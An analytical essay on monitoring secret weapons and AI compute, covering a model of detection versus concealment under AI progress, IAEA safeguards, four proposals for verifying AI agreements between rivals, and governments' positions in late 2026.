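Detection will get harder if new technology improves states' ability to hide their work faster than it improves others' ability to find it. Allison and Herzog (2025) model this race mathematically in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They offer the model as a way to organise thinking about secret nuclear weapons programmes and don't claim it predicts the future.

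Technologies such as AI, 3D printing and precision machining could let a state manage with fewer specialists, foreign suppliers and conspicuous buildings. Satellites, sensors and software for searching trade data help the other side. The model gives hiding a score of 20 today and detection a score of 50. The hiding score then follows an S-shaped curve:

hiding score after t years = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt))

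Here g is the growth rate. The score levels off at 120 because even excellent AI can't remove the physical limits on making bomb material. The detection score rises in jumps because governments tend to improve their methods after a crisis. It normally gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 in year 7.

The chance of catching a secret programme depends on the gap between the scores. It is roughly even when they are equal and falls towards a minimum of 10% as the score for hiding exceeds the other. Allison and Herzog assume one attempt every 20 years, reasoning that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance of starting one in any year. They check this rate against the four secret programmes that outsiders have discovered since 1991, but that count leaves out any that are still hidden.

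They model three speeds of progress, in which hiding technology initially doubles every three years ("Limited AI"), every 25 months ("Disruptive AI") or every 7 months ("Transformative AI"). They also model a detection "moonshot", with gains of 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. In some versions, more states try when hiding has a large lead over detection, which can raise the rate of attempts up to fourfold. The table shows the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years.

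| Scenario | Normal upgrades | Moonshot | Normal upgrades, more states tempted | Moonshot, more states tempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The moonshot nearly eliminates the risk if AI improves slowly but achieves little if AI improves very fast. Allison and Herzog conclude that in the fast case governments would have to restrict the hiding technologies themselves or give states fewer reasons to want a bomb.

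These results depend heavily on the chosen inputs. In the model, the chance of detection drops sharply once hiding takes the lead. At today's gap it is more than 99.99%, although Allison and Herzog meant to match a target of about 90%, and real inspectors missed Iraq's programme. When hiding is 10 points ahead, it falls to about 12%. A reader can therefore reproduce most of the table by counting the years in which hiding leads. In Limited AI with normal upgrades, hiding leads for the last 3.7 years. Multiplying by 0.05 attempts a year and a 90% chance of escape gives the published figure of 0.17 undetected attempts, which corresponds to a 16% chance of at least one. If the true rate of attempts were twice as high, the expected number of undetected attempts would also double.

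The moonshot's best result also depends on ending the model's run after ten years. By the model's formula, hiding would overtake the improved detectors about four months later. In Transformative AI, the moonshot fails because it raises detection only to 82, while hiding can reach 120. Allison and Herzog tried ceilings on hiding from 100 to 140 but none below 82, although a ceiling that low would let detection eventually regain the lead. Since the scores don't measure anything physical, nobody can say which ceiling is realistic.

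Their tests show that the risk more than doubles if they assume that many more states will be tempted. They also recommend raising the minimum chance of detection, for instance by sampling the air more widely for radioactive traces. In the main text they write that raising it from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but the formula gives a fall of only about 6%, because the chance of escaping detection drops from 90% to 85%. Their appendix reports a much smaller effect than the main text, consistent with the formula.

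The model shows that detection will fall behind if hiding improves steadily and detection improves only in small, late jumps, but it provides no evidence that this is happening. Its growth rates come from the spread of 3D printing and the progress of computer chips and AI models, and an AI model twice as capable may not make an enrichment plant twice as easy to hide. The plant still needs uranium, thousands of machines and electricity. AI may help more with the final design and assembly of a weapon, which a state can do in small laboratories and outsiders already struggle to detect.

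## Can rivals monitor each other by agreement, and what does monitoring provoke?

Rival governments have monitored each other's nuclear material and missiles by agreement for decades. By early December 2026 no government had publicly accepted similar monitoring of AI computing, although researchers had drafted several detailed plans. The plans look workable for large data centres. But inspections give a rival information it could use for theft or attack, and a state that fears this may hide more of its research.

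Satellites and spies can watch a state without its consent, but they see less than inspectors do. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that such methods can give a rough picture of a rival's investment in computing and electricity, but can't reliably show what it is computing. With the owner's consent, an inspector can count the chips, read their serial numbers and ask for records of their use.

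Agreements can also make spying easier. In SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement, and in several later treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means", which included satellites. Each side could use its own satellites to check the other's missile numbers instead of taking its word for them.

### How nuclear safeguards work

Most states without nuclear weapons have agreed to declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. At each plant, the operator regularly measures the material on hand and compares it with the accounts:

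missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

IAEA inspectors repeat some of the measurements themselves. They also install cameras and seals, so anyone who moves material between visits will probably leave evidence.

The accounts can be only as accurate as the measurements behind them. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. If a large plant separates 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1%, the annual accounts can't show whether 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs, are missing. Inspectors at such plants therefore check the accounts more often and depend heavily on the cameras and seals.

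Even perfect accounts cover only declared material. To find undeclared sites, inspectors can check trade records and test dust from buildings for traces of enriched uranium, and they may also need tips from intelligence services.

Inspectors used samples and intelligence tips in North Korea. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. Samples from the plant suggested that it had separated plutonium in three different years. The United States then supplied satellite pictures of two places that might hold waste from the undeclared work, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The inspectors had caught a false declaration, which satellites alone could not have done. But they could not make North Korea open the two sites, and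 their discovery set off a crisis.

### Four plans for AI

Scher and Thiergart would start much as the IAEA does, with inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. Governments could begin this immediately if they were willing to let the inspectors in.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, proposes six layers of checks. Security features inside the chips would record what the chips do. Separate devices would read the data passing between chips, and sensors would measure things like power use. The other three layers rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and each state's own intelligence services. Baker and colleagues think any one layer, fully built, could verify an agreement by itself.

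If six independent layers each missed a violation half the time, all six would miss it only one time in 64. But the layers that rely on people are probably not independent, because a government that frightens its researchers into silence weakens both the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

The most demanding plan is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers there fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Within 120 days, each state would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The register would list each cluster's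 location and, where available, the chips' serial numbers. States would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

| Plan | What states declare | What intelligence services do | Smallest activity covered | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Where chips are and what they are doing | Back up the tracking of chips | Possibly sites of about 5,000 chips | None for inspections, years for most other methods |
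| Baker and colleagues | How large groups of chips are used | Look for every kind of violation, as one of six layers | Thousands of chips for several months | Little for interviews, much more for devices |
| Harack and colleagues | What data centres are computing | Follow the growth of computing and power supply | Small data centres as well as large ones | A few years of serious effort |
| Scher and colleagues | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Help find hidden chips and secret projects | Training above 10²² operations | 120 days for the register, two to five years for secure chips |

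The plans differ less about preparation than the last column suggests. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, while Scher and Thiergart think states could verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon. The difference is mostly about access, because much of the new technology is needed only if a state won't let foreign inspectors stand beside its chips. Such a state has to wait for devices that reveal less.

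The thresholds are much further apart. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave small projects alone, while Scher and colleagues start at 16 chips, because an undeclared cluster of that size would need two years to reach their limit of 10²⁴ operations. But their draft has a gap, because it also limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations, which 16 chips could reach in 73 days. Anyone can already download the weights of many capable models, so a secret project might well improve one of these instead of training a new model.

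Better algorithms would make even this threshold too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two chips could do the work of 16 after two years. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into better training methods, and check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and whistleblowers.

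### Accounting for chip time

Chips are easier to count than plutonium because each one has a serial number, whereas small amounts of plutonium can be lost in a plant's pipes. But plutonium is dangerous wherever it is, while a chip can switch from permitted to banned work within a day, so inspectors have to track what chips are used for over time as well as where they are.

Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The operator keeps a record of every job, inspectors check the record, and the operator must then show that the remaining chip time is too short for a banned training run. At the speed that Scher and colleagues assume, 10²⁴ operations take about 280,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so a banned run would need less than 4% of them, and inspectors who had accounted for 95% of the time could still have missed one.

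Some other proposals set the limit at 10²⁷ operations. A banned run would then occupy the whole data centre for more than three years, so rough accounts would be enough to detect it. A low limit therefore makes declared sites harder to check too, for much the same reason that a large plutonium plant is harder to check than a small one.

### Why hidden computing is the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the monitors' work into three tasks: keeping declared chips from breaking the rules, making sure new chips enter the system, and finding hidden ones. They argue that the search for hidden chips will fail first as thresholds fall. As a crude last resort for the other two tasks, governments can cut the power to a declared data centre or stop the few factories that make advanced chips. Neither step affects a hidden cluster, and satellites become unreliable for finding one at around 10,000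 chips.

If the search for hidden sites fails, "the regime monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, two of which include no measures for finding such sites. But they don't conclude that researchers should concentrate on detection, because progress may be easier on the other two tasks.

Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they don't consider legal, commercial or sovereignty objections, or what states should do after finding a violation. They also don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which is the most serious omission for an agreement between rivals. Scher and colleagues would rely on a country's own authorities to find its smaller clusters, using sales records, compulsory reporting and police investigations. These are good tools against a company that is hiding chips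 from its government. But if the government is hiding the chips, the same officials will help conceal them, and a rival will have to depend on spies, defectors and surprise inspections.

### What a rival could do with the access

Theft is a bigger worry in AI inspections than in nuclear ones, because a model's weights may fit on a portable drive and a valuable training method on a sheet of paper. Harack and colleagues also expect armies and intelligence agencies to use AI for secret work, so inspectors could learn secrets well beyond AI itself.

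Governments have used inspections for spying before. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's presence in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The inspectors had left the previous month, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back in.

A register of data centres could also help an attacker choose targets. Scher and colleagues present this partly as an advantage, since gathering chips into fewer places makes them "easier to surveil and disable if necessary". A rival's military would see that as a threat. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants that IAEA inspectors had been visiting. The sites were so well known that the attackers hardly needed the inspectors' reports to find them, but Iran had learned that admitting inspectors would not protect its plants. In July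 it suspended its cooperation with the agency, and in the following months inspectors could not check its stock of highly enriched uranium.

A register of data centres would be more useful to an attacker if its size threshold were lower, because it would then reveal small sites that a rival might otherwise never locate. The danger of attack is a much weaker argument against declaring the largest centres, which any state with good satellites can find anyway.

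Rules can reveal which research matters. American censors took this risk in 1943 when they sent newspapers a list of atomic subjects to avoid. Under the draft treaty, larger permitted training runs could use only methods on an approved list. A researcher in a country outside the agreement could look for promising methods missing from the list.

Monitoring may also push work into secrecy. India hid its nuclear test preparations better after American protests showed what satellites could detect. Scher and colleagues think large secret government data centres probably don't exist yet, but negotiations over a register would give governments a reason to set some chips aside before it took effect. The draft treaty forbids owners to split up clusters to stay below the limit, but that rule would apply only once the treaty was in force, and talks could take years.

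Governments could also abuse monitoring at home. Baker and colleagues warn that it could concentrate information and power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that letting a handful of people control a superintelligence would be far worse. This argument is persuasive only to readers who think superintelligence is likely.

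### How far the replies go

Supporters of monitoring have their best answer to the objection that inspections would let rivals steal secrets. An operator could first hand over a digital fingerprint of its code, data and saved results, which reveals nothing about them but exposes any later change. An inspector would then choose parts of the training run at random, and a computer that both sides trust would repeat them and compare the results with the saved ones. Only the outcome of that comparison would leave the building. If 1% of the records were false, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

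This requires a data centre that American and Chinese engineers both believe is secure, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They think a simpler method is especially promising, in which owners link chips closely in groups of, say, 128 but allow each group only a slow connection to the outside. Answering users' questions needs little outside traffic, while training across many groups needs a great deal. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. Whether this works depends on where the limit on training compute is set. By the same arithmetic, a single group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months but would need 250 years to reach 10²⁷.

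Shared inspectors partly address the risk of spying. An international body can mix nationalities, and a state can object to particular inspectors. But rivals also have to agree on when inspectors may go in. The draft treaty would have the United States and China jointly approve surprise inspections, and the article on their council requires consensus for such decisions. This seems to let either country block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which a surprise inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

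Supporters also argue that ignorance feeds arms races. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and the United States hurried to build its own at great expense. In September 1961, American analysts cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 after seeing satellite pictures. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, so better information didn't end the race by itself. AI monitoring would probably calm a government that wrongly believed it was behind, but it might alarm one that discovered it wasn't ahead.

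### Where governments stood in late 2026

The European Union has gone furthest in examining AI companies. The Next Web reported in August that, since the 2nd of that month, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply to companies that sell in Europe. They don't let one government inspect another's computing, and the law exempts military uses.

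The United States has preferred voluntary measures. In September, President Trump gathered leading executives to sign an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*, 2026). At a summit in Washington the same month, he and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

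On 9 November President Macron of France hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries that signed, including Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) counts six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

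The signers promised common methods for testing models, faster reporting of serious incidents and safe channels for whistleblowers. Developers also promised to be able to shut down models, even during training. The text lists verification as a priority but does not require signers to declare chips or admit inspectors. Of the five companies that own most of the world's AI chips, only Microsoft signed.

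Trump and Xi met again ten days later in Shenzhen. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they had not settled their disputes over AI chips and export controls. The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

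Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how this will work. The promise would be very hard to check. Harack and colleagues expect rules on AI weapons to be verifiable only to a limited degree, even after five years of work.

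In a speech in Barbados on 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Participants at the same meeting proposed shared regional pools of chips for poorer countries. A few such pools would be much easier to monitor than the same chips scattered among hundreds of owners.

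Chinese and Western researchers are at least studying the problem together. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examined how the two countries might turn broad AI commitments into specific claims that each could check. They caution that some methods are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research and testing.

The incident channel is the closest the two governments have come to mutual monitoring, but it only lets them discuss what each chooses to report. After setting up their hotline in 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to agree, in SALT I, not to interfere with each other's satellites.
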